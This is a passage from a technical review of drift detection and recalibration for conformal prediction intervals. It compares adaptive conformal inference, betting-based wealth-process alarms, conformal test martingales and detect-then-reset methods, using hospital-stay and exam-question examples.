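ACI makes recent coverage, for example over the last 500 outcomes, a poor gauge of drift, although most operators would more naturally watch it than the level. By the same running count, the number of excess misses in any window depends only on how much the level changed within it. If the level has been stuck at 0.014 for a year, coverage looks on target. In the worked example, the 17 excess misses can lower coverage over 500 outcomes to 86.5% at worst, and coverage returns to 90% once the window has moved past them.

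Operators may also overestimate how large a dip in coverage must be to exceed chance variation if they treat misses as independent. Under ACI, each miss makes the next less likely. Atarmla shows that over a long window of L outcomes, the variation in the miss rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L, compared with 1/√L for independent misses. For ACI with γ = 0.005, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points over 500 outcomes, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would need 12 excess misses. Assuming independence raises the standard deviation to 1.3 points and the threshold to 20 excess misses. The example produces only 17, so on average an alarm with that higher threshold would stay silent.

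Atarmla compared the two kinds of band in simulations of the threshold form, using windows of 800 outcomes. Neither band raised a false alarm. When drift kept the miss rate 1.2 points too high, the correct band detected the drift in all 40 runs, while the band for independent misses never did. Even with the correct band, rolling coverage returns to normal after an abrupt change, whereas the adapted level stays displaced.

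Coverage can't serve as an independent check for drift, because the method itself keeps it on target. In Gibbs and Candès's stock data, coverage stayed within the range expected from chance even through the 2008 crisis. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tested an online conformal method on a language model's answers to ten-option exam questions. The method missed 10.7% of the time after a harmful shift towards philosophy questions, compared with 10.1% when there was no shift. A fixed threshold on the same scores missed 48.6%. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) objects on similar grounds that ACI controls only the average of the misses that occur, not the true chance of a miss.

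### A refreshed calibration set erases the displacement

So far we have assumed a fixed calibration set. Many systems instead use a sliding window, in which each new score replaces the oldest. The level then gradually returns to 0.1 even though the errors have not shrunk.

In the worked example, α* is the share of calibration scores above 2.467. That share is 1.4% among scores from before the change and 10% among scores from after it, so α* rises in a straight line from 0.014 to 0.1 as new scores fill the window. With a window of 250, the adapted level on average reaches its low of about 0.058 some 125 outcomes after the change, then climbs. This low is just above the alarm line, so whether the alarm goes off depends on chance. After 250 outcomes the window contains no old scores, and within a few hundred more the level is practically back at 0.1, although the intervals are still 50% wider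 than before the change.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* simulated changes of this kind with a window of 250 scores and errors that grew by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Coverage recovered after each change, but the intervals stayed wider for as long as the errors stayed large. With a sliding window, the lasting sign of drift is therefore in the calibration scores rather than in the adapted level.

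Longer windows erase the displacement more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used the last 1,250 trading days for their stocks, which would spread the level's return to 0.1 over about five years and leave plenty of time for an alarm. A fixed calibration set would make the level a good long-term record of drift, but they advise against it. They argue that under drift, old scores stop reflecting the current situation, and α* may then swing so widely that ACI has trouble following it.

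This is the most serious objection to the view, but the operator can get around it with little extra effort by running a second copy of ACI with a calibration set that never changes. The second copy is used only for its level, and the patients' intervals come from the copy whose calibration set is refreshed. Anyone who adopts this fix has to give up the claim that the correction in use is itself the alarm.

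### Other reasons for the level to move

The band of 0.015 assumes that misses on stable data are independent apart from ACI's own feedback, but real errors often come in runs. Zaffran and colleagues simulated a series in which each error was 0.99 times the last plus some noise, and this process never changed. With the level fixed at 0.1, the intervals covered only 72.6% of 500 outcomes. ACI with γ = 0.01 covered 90%, which it could do only by moving its level, even though there was no drift.

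Even with moderate clustering, where the correlation between one miss and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the standard deviation of the level rises from 0.015 to about 0.026. An alarm line at 0.055 would then produce false alarms roughly ten times as often. An operator could estimate the band from a quiet period instead of using the formula, but with a memory of 200 outcomes, a year of daily data contains fewer than two independent readings of the level. Alarms built on betting can also offer a guarantee on false alarms, which the band lacks.

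If hospital stays are harder to predict every winter, the level will fall every winter and recover by summer. The alarm correctly signals larger errors, but staff who receive it each January will soon ignore it. Retraining the model also moves the level. If the new version makes smaller errors and the calibration scores still come from the old one, the level rises, just as it would if the patients had become easier to predict. A record of retraining dates would distinguish these causes in most cases, but the level alone can't, because it tracks only the number of misses. Very slow drift may not move the level enough to distinguish it from noise.

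### An untested alarm

There seems to be no published test of an alarm based on α_t, and no documented case of a hospital or company relying on one. The alarm lines at 0.055 and 0.145 follow from theory, and nobody appears to have measured how often they would give false alarms on real data or how much drift they would miss. Published plots show that the level moves when conditions change, but not where to set an alarm line or how often it would be wrong.

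*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025), which adapts factory control charts, similarly suggests treating a sudden widening of the prediction interval as a signal. With a sliding window, the interval's width has an advantage over the adapted level because the interval stays wide after the level has returned to its earlier value.

*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) describes an online conformal method for language models that computes its own drift score. An early draft called the score a useful diagnostic, so the researchers tested whether it predicted failures to keep the promised error limit. On prompts from a collection used to study toxic text, steps with the highest scores had fewer failures than other steps. In all three families of real data, failure rates tended to be lower after larger jumps in the score. The paper concludes that the score measures how unusual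 a prompt is and should not serve as an alarm. α_t may well do better, because it is computed from actual misses rather than from the prompts. But the researchers learned that their score was unreliable only by testing it, and no one has yet tested α_t this way.

The closest working method to an alarm on α_t is the detector in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026). It adds up the same difference between target and actual coverage, but at a fixed threshold, so no correction can stop the sum from growing. It also checks the sum from every possible starting point in its window, so that a long period with few misses can't cancel the excess that follows. Such a period can delay an alarm on ACI's level. If the level has climbed to 0.14 during a quiet spring, reaching the alarm line takes 17 excess misses instead of nine.

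## The case for a separate alarm on a frozen reference

On this view, repair and detection need different methods. The hospital lets ACI widen the intervals that the bed manager uses, and also keeps the old threshold of 3.6 days as a frozen reference that nobody acts on. Suppose ACI has raised the working threshold to 5.2 days, and a patient's stay differs from the prediction by four days. The bed manager's interval covers that stay, but the frozen interval misses it. A test compares the rate of frozen misses with the promised one in ten, and no correction can reduce the number of those misses. Keeping the old threshold requires one comparison per patient. If the hospital also retrains the model, it has to keep a copy of the old one running.

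*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) shows that a monitoring test and a generalisation of ACI are closely related, because both use the running count of excess misses. The test raises an alarm when the count passes a limit, while the generalisation of ACI uses the count to enlarge its prediction sets.

### Betting against the promise

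The usual tool for such a test is a wealth process. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, patient after patient, that the model misses more often than promised. Let M_t be 1 for a miss and 0 for a covered outcome, let b be the promised miss rate, and let λ be the stake. After each outcome her wealth is

E_t = E_{t−1}(1 + λ(M_t − b)).

With b = 0.1 and λ = 2, a miss multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, and a covered outcome multiplies it by 0.8. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so she breaks even on average. She should expect to lose if the rate is lower and gain if it is higher, so large wealth is evidence that the miss rate is above the promised 10%. The stake λ can be anything up to 1/b, which is 10 here, and at that maximum a single covered outcome would reduce her wealth to zero.

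The operator chooses an acceptable chance δ of a false alarm and raises the alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Three misses in a row at the start are enough to reach it, because 2.8³ is about 22. Four misses among the first nine outcomes are also enough.

If the true miss rate is 30%, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth rises by an average of 0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.153 per outcome. It has to reach ln 20, or 3.0, to trigger the alarm, which takes about 20 outcomes on average, or slightly more because the last miss usually carries her wealth past 20. In the earlier example of errors that grow by half, a frozen threshold misses 27% of the time, and a gambler who starts betting when the errors grow needs about 25 outcomes. The alarm line on ACI's adapted level needed about 70, but the comparison is rough because the two alarms have different false-alarm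 limits.

The false-alarm guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. If the promise holds, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as she has 20 units. Stopping can't make a fair or losing game profitable, so her expected final wealth is at most 1. If she had a chance p of reaching 20, her expected wealth would be at least 20p, so p can't exceed 1/20. The bound covers the whole life of the system, so staff can check the wealth after every patient without adding to the risk of a false alarm.

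Ordinary significance tests don't keep their stated error rate when they are repeated as data arrive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard confidence limit with a 10% error rate. When they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%. An operator can divide the 10% among all the planned checks, but the test then loses much of its power to detect real change.

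### Choosing the stake

The stake determines which changes the gambler can profit from. With a stake of 2, her wealth tends to shrink unless the miss rate is above roughly 18%, so a steady rate of 15% would probably never set off the alarm. The best stake against a true miss rate p is (p − b)/(b(1 − b)), which is 0.56 for a rate of 15%. Even with the best stake for each rate, detection takes about 245 outcomes at 15% and about 1,400 at 12%.

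Quiet periods cause a second problem. While the miss rate is 10%, a gambler who always stakes 2 loses money in a typical run. If the rate jumps to 30% after 1,000 quiet outcomes, she needs about 660 more outcomes to win back her losses and reach 20. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, point out that the delay grows in proportion to the length of the quiet period for any fixed stake.

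One remedy is to set the stake from past outcomes. Timans and colleagues' rule raises the stake when the average of past misses exceeds the promised rate and otherwise sets it to zero. Another remedy is to divide the initial unit of money among many gamblers who start at different times. Suppose the one who starts at outcome τ gets a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). The gambler who starts right after the 1,000 quiet outcomes has only about a millionth of a unit and must multiply it by about 20 million. At a miss rate of 30%, she does so in about 110 outcomes instead of 660.

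Liu and colleagues refine this idea for tests on scores and prove that, under a lifelong limit on false alarms, every method's detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the quiet period. On simulated data and corrupted images, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods after 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations.

### Testing the miss rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should respond to harmful shifts and ignore benign ones, because staff have to spend time on every alarm. The operator picks an error measure, such as the miss rate, and a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The alarm goes off once there is enough evidence that the current error rate exceeds the original rate by more than the tolerance. Neither rate is known exactly, so the method compares a lower confidence limit on the current rate with an upper limit on the original one,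 which it computes once from a set of labelled cases. In one simulation with 1,000 such cases, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the estimate of the original rate, so with a five-point tolerance, the lower limit on the current rate had to be about 7.5 points above that estimate before the alarm could go off.

They tested the method on an image classifier that issued 90% prediction sets. They added fog to the images at three levels of severity, and only the densest consistently set off the alarm. In a second test, on handwritten digits, shifting the digit's position looked like the least harmful corruption to people but did the most damage to the classifier.

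When the data drift, their test concerns the average error rate since deployment. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also compares such an average with the model's risk under normal conditions. After a long period with few errors, this average rises slowly when the model starts to fail. If the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% after 1,000 outcomes, the average takes another 333 outcomes to pass 15%.

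Timans and colleagues instead test whether the miss rate exceeds the promised rate at any time. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on 11 years of satellite images of buildings and land use, then ran it on images from the following five years. The miss rate dipped slightly in the second year and then rose steeply. Their wealth process detected the violations sooner than the other methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the average miss rate so far with 10% was faster, but it rejected some thresholds before a violation had occurred.

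The method runs one wealth process for each of many candidate thresholds and removes a threshold from the list when its wealth reaches the limit. If the list becomes empty, no candidate is adequate and the model itself needs work. But a threshold still on the list isn't certified as safe. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it does not protect an operator who keeps switching to whichever threshold remains.

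The strongest evidence that a miss-rate alarm can separate harmful from harmless drift comes from the exam questions in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, where an online correction had kept the miss rate close to 10% throughout. Prasanjit Dubey and Xiaoming Huo switched the questions to a single subject after the first 500 and used a separate audit to determine which switches were harmful. The wealth process raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful switch, and in 86% of them it did so within 1,000 questions of the change. It raised no alarm in 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch. These runs replayed stored scores on small fixed pools of questions, so the alarm may not separate harmful from harmless drift as cleanly in live use.

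Dubey and Huo also compared the alarm with CUSUM charts in simulations. They set up the charts with the exact miss rate after the change, which no operator would know. The charts detected a small rise, from 10% to 12.3%, in 92% of runs, against 60% for the wealth process. The two differed little on larger rises. But the charts' alarm limits were right only for the planned 5,000 outcomes. By 20,000 outcomes, charts with the same limits had given a false alarm in at least 19% of runs without any change, compared with 3.6% for the wealth process.

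In further simulations, late outcomes did not change the number of cases needed for detection. A fixed delay in outcomes postponed detection by exactly the length of the delay, which is 90 days for the clinic in the earlier example.

### Testing the scores

An outcome's score contains much more information than whether the outcome is a miss. A conformal test martingale, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, uses the score's rank among all earlier scores. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, by the same argument that supports the coverage guarantee. The gambler bets that ranks will be unusually high or low, and Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

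Such a test responds to any persistent change in the ranks, whether or not it matters. Dubey and Huo altered simulated scores in three ways that did not change which outcomes were covered. The martingale raised an alarm in 14%, 96% and 97% of runs, while the wealth process on misses did so in 0.3%. An operator who wants to hear about every change would count the martingale's alarms as successes, but one who has promised only a miss rate would see them as wasted effort.

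The standard version has the same weakness as ACI with a sliding window. After a change, the new scores join the reference, so later scores look increasingly normal. Shalev Shaer and colleagues therefore froze the reference in 2026, as Liu and colleagues explain. But if the frozen scores happen to be a little low, new scores will keep ranking slightly too high on average, and the gambler can get rich without any drift. Shaer's method deducts enough from the payoff of every bet to cover the largest plausible error of this kind. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, the deduction is 0.043 per unit staked, so the average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to rise from 0.5 to above 0.543 or fall below 0.457 before the gambler can expect a profit.

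Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by working out the exact odds. The hospital's 20 calibration errors divide the number line into 21 slots. The first new error is equally likely to land in any of them. If it lands in the fifth, the second has a 2/22 chance of landing there too, and a 1/22 chance for each of the others, because the first result suggests that the fifth slot covers more of the population than it seemed to. In general, with n calibration scores, the chance that the t-th new score lands in slot j is

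(1 + number of earlier new scores in slot j)/(n + t).

A gambler who bets against these odds needs no tax, and the false-alarm limit holds for a reference of any size. However, the odds gradually adjust to the drift. If drift is present from the start, the expected payoff per unit staked shrinks in proportion to (n + 1)/(n + t), so it has halved by the time there are as many new scores as old ones. Kuang and Xia prove that a fixed calibration set caps the power of every detector that makes no assumptions about the shape of the data. For example, with only 20 old patients, nobody can be sure whether the new patients are unusual or the old ones were, even after collecting more new patients.

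### Testing the stated probabilities

Some models predict a distribution instead of a single value. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's stay is normally distributed with a mean of 6 days and a standard deviation of 2, and the patient stays 8 days. The model gave an 84% chance to a stay of 8 days or less, so the outcome's position in the predicted distribution is 0.84. If the model's probabilities are right, these positions spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is overconfident, they shift towards 0 and 1. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) bets that the distribution of these positions will change, so its method can detect a loss of calibration even when the model's accuracy stays the same.

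Farran compared the new method with seven common drift detectors at their default settings on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before the drift and 2,500 after. The new method gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in all the others. Detection took an average of 77 cases after an abrupt change and 189 after a gradual one, but 1,919 when the drift began in a small region of the inputs and spread. Four of the seven common detectors gave false alarms in about 90% of streams or more. But ADWIN, which compares averages over windows of varying length, gave false alarms in only 0.9% of streams and had shorter delays for all three kinds of drift, at 27, 27 and 115 cases. The new method's advantage is that its false-alarm limit holds for any length of use, but 2,500 drift-free cases are too few to show how useful that is.

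The method also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and it raises none when a model's probabilities have been equally wrong from the start. It ranks each position among all earlier ones, so the evidence of a change weakens as cases from after the change accumulate. A frozen reference would prevent this, though Farran presents the lack of a clean reference period as a convenience.

### Adapting to mild shifts

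If a sepsis model is used on more young adults than before, a conformal test martingale may raise an alarm even though young adults are easier to predict. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use this example in *WATCH* to argue that a monitor should adjust to mild shifts in the inputs and raise an alarm only when adjustment fails. Their system runs two wealth processes. The first bets only on changes in the inputs. When its wealth passes a set level, the system freezes the calibration set and trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. It uses the classifier's output to estimate how much more common each kind of case has become, and weights the calibration scores accordingly. The second process bets that new scores do not fit the weighted calibration scores.

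If only the second process detects a change, the likely cause is concept drift, because the outcomes have changed while the inputs look the same. If both detect one, the likely cause is a shift in the inputs too extreme to correct by weighting, such as a move to patients much older than any in the training data.

Prinster and colleagues tested the adjustment on neural networks that made predictions from data on medical spending, superconductors and bike sharing. After the first 500 of 3,000 test cases, they changed the mix of inputs in a way that did not reduce coverage. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale crossed its alarm limit on all three datasets, while WATCH stayed below it, kept coverage on target and narrowed its intervals.

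A second experiment mixed clean and corrupted images in varying proportions. At the mildest level of corruption, WATCH averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms compared with 34.3 for the ordinary martingale, but it missed slightly more shifts (6.6 against 5.9). At the most severe level, WATCH had a shorter average delay (130 observations against 170) and missed fewer shifts (0.9 against 1.2). Prinster and colleagues classed shifts in these tests as harmless or harmful by the severity of the corruption, not by how much they hurt the model.

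Their third experiment introduced concept drift and compared the average number of cases until the alarm, with a false-alarm limit of 1% for every method:

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Miss-rate test of Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 121 | 121 | 514 |
| Superconductors | 176 | 174 | 985 |
| Bike sharing | 183 | 183 | 685 |

The miss-rate test was about four to six times slower than the martingales because it uses only whether each outcome is a miss, not its full rank, and must also allow for uncertainty about the original miss rate. Speed is therefore an argument for testing scores, but the resulting alarm may reflect something other than a change in the promised coverage.

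WATCH's false-alarm limit holds only if the estimated weights are right. A bad estimate can set off the alarm even when the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, so staff would be investigating a fault in the monitor.

### Replacing the model without losing the evidence

A frozen reference causes a problem when the hospital replaces the model. Continuing to test the old version provides no information about the new one, but starting a new test after each replacement adds another chance of a false alarm and discards the evidence accumulated so far. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* offers a way to replace the model as often as the operator likes while keeping a single false-alarm limit.

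The operator must choose the new model before collecting the labelled cases that calibrate it. Using the same cases for both favours candidates that did well on them by chance. When Dubey and Huo simulated picking the best of 100 candidates on the calibration cases, the miss rate was 15.9% against a target of 10%, compared with 9.9% when they calibrated on fresh cases.

The fresh cases yield a threshold and a certificate, which is an upper limit on the new model's true miss rate. This limit replaces b in the wealth process, and it has to be higher than the target because a calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. With the hospital's 20 calibration patients and 95% confidence, the limit would be 21.6%, far too loose to test a 10% target. Dubey and Huo used 100 cases and 98.75% confidence, which gives 17.5%. With 1,000 cases, the limit would be about 12%. The alarm is designed not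 to sound when the true miss rate is between the target and the limit.

Every certificate has some chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of certificates. With 100 independent certificates at 5% each, it is 99.4%. The operator therefore divides one error budget among all certificates, including those for models that never go into use. If the number of replacements is unknown, the r-th certificate can get a share of 6/(π²r²) of the budget. The first gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the total never exceeds the budget however many follow. Because their shares are smaller, later certificates are looser unless they rest on more cases.

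The operator must also fix the threshold, the limit and the stake before each outcome. In a simulation that set the limit after seeing the outcome, 15% of runs gave a false alarm, although the budget was 5%. Finally, the wealth carries over from each model to the next. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most the certificate budget plus the chance δ that Ville's inequality allows. In the proof, all bets are void as soon as any certificate is wrong. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm with every certificate correct, and the certificate budget bounds the chance that any certificate is wrong. With 2.5% for each part, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 40, and the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however many models the operator uses.

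Dubey and Huo ran real language models on 4,000 exam questions of the same kind and, partway through, replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. They repeated this 200 times. When they calibrated the smaller model on fresh data, the miss rate was .089 both before and after the replacement. When they kept the threshold from the larger model's scores, the miss rate rose to .154. The two models score answers on different scales, so the inherited threshold averaged 4.92 when the smaller model needed 5.58, which made its answer sets too small. When the larger model replaced the smaller one, the inherited threshold was too loose, and the error happened to be harmless.

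The alarm did not detect the bad replacement in any of the 200 runs, because .154 is still below the limit of .175. Fresh calibration prevented the harm. When the questions also drifted towards an unfamiliar subject, the alarm went off after the replacement in 92.5% of runs with an upgrade and 95.5% of runs with a downgrade, even with proper calibration, so the new model did not hide the drift. The experiment covers only one replacement per run and replays stored scores, so the case for unlimited replacements rests on the proof and on simulations without real models.

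### The call for a monitoring standard

Few medical AI products have such a test. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and want developers to replace them with tests that have stated error rates.

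One proposal is to test for changes in the data separately from loss of performance. A hospital would first test whether its patients or their outcomes differ from those before deployment. If they do, it would test whether performance has fallen by more than a margin clinicians consider meaningful, and then look for the patient groups most affected.

Dolin and colleagues also object to models that update themselves continuously. Such models need a steady supply of labelled outcomes and have no stable version to audit. Without an external test, they may also fit noise and lose accuracy without anyone noticing. The need for an external test applies equally to ACI, which updates the threshold rather than the model.

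However, they are also sceptical of conformal monitoring. They argue that it responds only after prediction sets have grown, that it does not distinguish between kinds of drift, and that it assumes exchangeability, which correlated hospital data often violate. The first objection applies more to an operator who watches the width of ACI's intervals than to one who bets on scores against a frozen reference. WATCH partly answers the second. The third is serious, because correlated cases can make a martingale raise an alarm when there is no drift.

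Dolin and colleagues prefer two-sample tests, which compare a batch of cases from before deployment with a batch from after. The tests they list also assume that cases within each batch are independent. A hospital that repeated such a test every week at the 5% level would soon have the problem that Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated, unless it used a sequential version such as a wealth process.

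## The case for detecting a change and then recalibrating afresh

An alarm from a wealth process signals that the hospital's threshold of 3.6 days no longer gives the promised coverage, but it doesn't supply a new threshold. The obvious next step is to drop the old calibration set, collect new outcomes and set the threshold again. On this view, that is the right way to correct for drift in general. Old errors are good evidence about new patients while conditions are stable, and each additional one makes the threshold more accurate, but they become misleading once conditions change, so the hospital should stop using them.

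Recalibrating only after a detected change avoids the small shifts that ACI makes to patients' intervals after every outcome, covered or missed, even on stable data. Each reset also has a date, so staff can look up what else happened that week. With ACI, someone has to work out from a gradually moving level whether and when anything changed.

### How DriftOCP works

Jiadong Liang, Zhimei Ren and Yuxin Chen develop the idea most fully in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. Their method, DriftOCP, divides time into rounds of 3, 9, 27, 81 outcomes and so on. In each round, the threshold stays fixed at a value that would have brought the previous round's miss rate closest to 10%. In a stable period, each new threshold is therefore based on three times as many outcomes as the one before.

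After each outcome, the method checks every block of consecutive outcomes that ends with the latest one and lies within the current round. For a block of k outcomes with m misses, it computes

|m − αk| / √k.

The method divides by √k because chance makes the excess of misses in a stable period grow roughly in proportion to √k. If the result for any block exceeds a limit σ, the method starts a new stage, again with a round of three outcomes. It keeps the old threshold for those three, then sets the next threshold from them alone.

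### What the theory guarantees

Liang and colleagues judge methods by their regret, which adds up the coverage errors of the individual prediction sets:

regret = sum over t of E|P(Y_t ∈ C_t, given the past) − (1 − α)|.

Errors in opposite directions cancel in long-run coverage but not in regret. Suppose a method ignores the data and randomly issues a set containing every possible outcome 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90%, but each set's coverage misses that target by either 10 or 90 percentage points, so regret grows by an average of 0.18 per outcome. ACI with a constant step has the same problem in a much milder form. With γ = 0.005 on stable data, its sets miss the target by about 1.2 points on average however long it runs, so its regret also grows in proportion to time.

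If the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times in T outcomes, DriftOCP's regret is at most of the order of √((N+1)T), leaving out logarithmic factors. With three changes in 10,000 outcomes, this expression is 200, or an average error of two percentage points per set. For smooth drift, the order is

√T + V^(1/3) T^(2/3),

where V measures the total movement of the score distribution. (It adds up the largest gap between the cumulative distributions at each time and the next.) With V = 1 and T = 10,000, this comes to about 564, or nearly six points per set. Smooth drift is harder because there is no single moment after which all the data are good.

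Liang and colleagues also prove that no method that sets its thresholds from past scores can guarantee a better rate in either setting, apart from logarithmic factors. Their results require independent observations and scores from a model trained on separate data, whereas ACI's long-run guarantee requires neither. A second version of the method works with models that keep learning, as long as replacing one training case barely changes the model's predictions.

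### A limit that nothing could reach

The rates omit constants, which are very large. The theorem sets the limit σ to 24√log(4τ), where τ is the time when the current round began. At τ = 1,000, the limit is about 69. A run of k straight misses gives a value of 0.9√k, so reaching the limit would take about 5,900 misses in a row.

The rounds at that stage are too short for this. Without an earlier reset, the round that begins closest to outcome 1,000 has only 2,187 outcomes, and even the next round, with 6,561, is slightly too short. With the theorem's limit, DriftOCP could not reset in the first 17,000 outcomes, even if every prediction set missed. The theorem correctly describes how regret grows over very long periods, but an operator can't use it to set the limit.

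Liang and colleagues used σ = 4, which 20 straight misses would exceed. They trained a random forest on 500 cases, then ran it unchanged on 10,000 more. The noise jumped twice in one simulation and grew steadily in another. In a third, the average outcome rose steadily, and in a fourth, nothing changed. They compared DriftOCP with the threshold form of ACI at three constant and two decaying step sizes. ACI showed the usual trade-off between steps that are too large and too small. DriftOCP's regret was comparable to ACI's with the best step size for each simulation, which an operator could choose only in hindsight.

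The first jump in those simulations was large, quadrupling the noise. If all of a model's errors quadruple, a threshold set for 90% coverage misses 68% of the time, and DriftOCP with σ = 4 needs about 50 outcomes to detect the change. When errors grow by half, as in the earlier example, it needs about 540, compared with about 70 for the alarm line on ACI's level and 25 for the gambler. Improvements take even longer to detect, because an unbroken run of covered outcomes would have to exceed 1,600 before DriftOCP signaled a change.

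A round may well end before there is enough evidence to detect a change. Suppose prediction errors become 50% larger midway through a round of 243. The sets miss 27% of the remaining 120 or so outcomes. Half the scores used to set the next threshold are old, so the sets miss about 16% of the next 729 outcomes, which is almost certainly too small an excess to trigger a reset. Only the following round has a threshold based entirely on new scores. By then there have been about 67 more misses than a 10% miss rate would give, compared with 17 more under ACI with γ = 0.005. Coverage returns to 90% without the method having recorded a change.

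With a lower limit, σ = 1.5, the same change would take only about 75 outcomes to detect. But three misses in a row would then be enough to trigger a reset, and such a run occurs about once in 1,100 outcomes on stable data.

### What a reset costs

With α = 0.1, split conformal prediction needs at least nine new outcomes before it can give a finite threshold. With exactly nine, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors. The 90% is still only an average over possible calibration sets. For independent cases, true coverage with a single set varies around the average as follows:

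| New outcomes | Error used as the threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | the largest | 90.0% | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 361st smallest | 90.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

A threshold calibrated on nine outcomes has a 5% chance of covering less than 72% of future patients. Halving the spread in coverage takes four times as many outcomes. ACI's level also varies on stable data, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when γ = 0.005, so after a needless reset the hospital needs about 400 outcomes to regain the accuracy it would have had with ACI.

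DriftOCP does not wait for nine outcomes, which lowers its coverage. If it always picks the lowest threshold that satisfies its rule, the nine patients after the first three get a threshold equal to the largest of three errors, which covers 75% on average. Average coverage is 80% for the next 27 patients and 86% for the 81 after them. A hospital could instead issue infinitely wide intervals until it has nine outcomes, or run ACI in the meantime.

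### Needless and late resets

Operators can choose the limit by simulation instead of taking it from a theorem. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that does this for many kinds of change detector. The package can set the limit for a chosen probability of ever giving a false alarm, or for a chosen average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. The average run length is the more useful target for a hospital that restarts its detector after every reset. A value of 10,000 means an average of one needless reset per 10,000 outcomes on stable data, which the hospital can weigh against the 400 less accurate outcomes that follow each reset.

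DriftOCP discards the outcomes that arrived between the change and the alarm, although they are the first evidence about the new conditions. An operator could keep them by estimating when the change happened, but an estimate that is too early lets old scores into the new calibration set. In the example where errors grow by half, if one score in five in that set is old, the miss rate is about 12%.

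The way Moen and colleagues search for changes suggests a compromise. Their package compares the data before and after a limited number of candidate dates, which are close together in the recent past and sparser further back. If 200 outcomes have arrived since a change, and at least as many before it, one of the candidates always lies between 100 and 200 outcomes back. Recalibrating from that candidate would keep at least half of the new outcomes and none of the old. But it is hard to know which candidate that is, because the one with the strongest evidence of a change may predate the change.

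### Changes announced in advance

Sometimes the date of a change is public. Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, studied how much a reset helps in that case, without the need for detection. One of the study's two methods drops all old scores on the announced date. The other restarts ACI on that date by recomputing its threshold from all the scores so far and taking larger steps for a while.

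Li proves that, for independent scores, the expected coverage error of the next interval after a full reset shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of new outcomes. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case, even if it knows the dates of the changes. In simulations where the average outcome jumped by five times the standard deviation of the noise, the error at the 50th forecast was 3.5 percentage points with a full reset, 8.1 with ordinary ACI, and 5.2 with AgACI, the best of five methods that did not use the date. When the announced change did not happen, the reset method's error was 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for DtACI.

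Someone auditing a finished period would prefer the restarted ACI. After a smaller simulated jump, its miss rate over the first 50 forecasts differed from the target by 0.8 points on average, compared with 3.2 for ordinary ACI and 4.9 for the full reset. But a good average for the period does not help a bed manager who relied on one of the early intervals.

The evidence for resets was much weaker with real changes. Li forecast daily changes in the ten-year US Treasury yield and reset the scores at each of 38 Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. On the tenth day after a decision, the coverage error averaged 12.8 points with resets, compared with 8.8 for ACI and 6.8 for DtACI. Li's threshold may explain part of this error. With nine scores, it falls between the eighth and ninth smallest, while the standard rule would use the ninth, so coverage tends to be too low. Still, resetting every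 few weeks for mostly small changes is bound to waste data.

Of nine real announced changes, only one was large enough for Li to expect a measurable gain from restarting ACI. It came on 1 October 2021, when Australia's electricity market began settling trades every five minutes. A 90% interval fixed beforehand covered only 51.5% of the next 400 days. Restarting did not solve the problem. The threshold each method had reached by the 50th day missed the target coverage over the remaining days by at least 45 percentage points. Prices probably kept changing long after the official date, which would have made the first 50 days a poor guide to the rest.

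### Keeping old data for conditions that return

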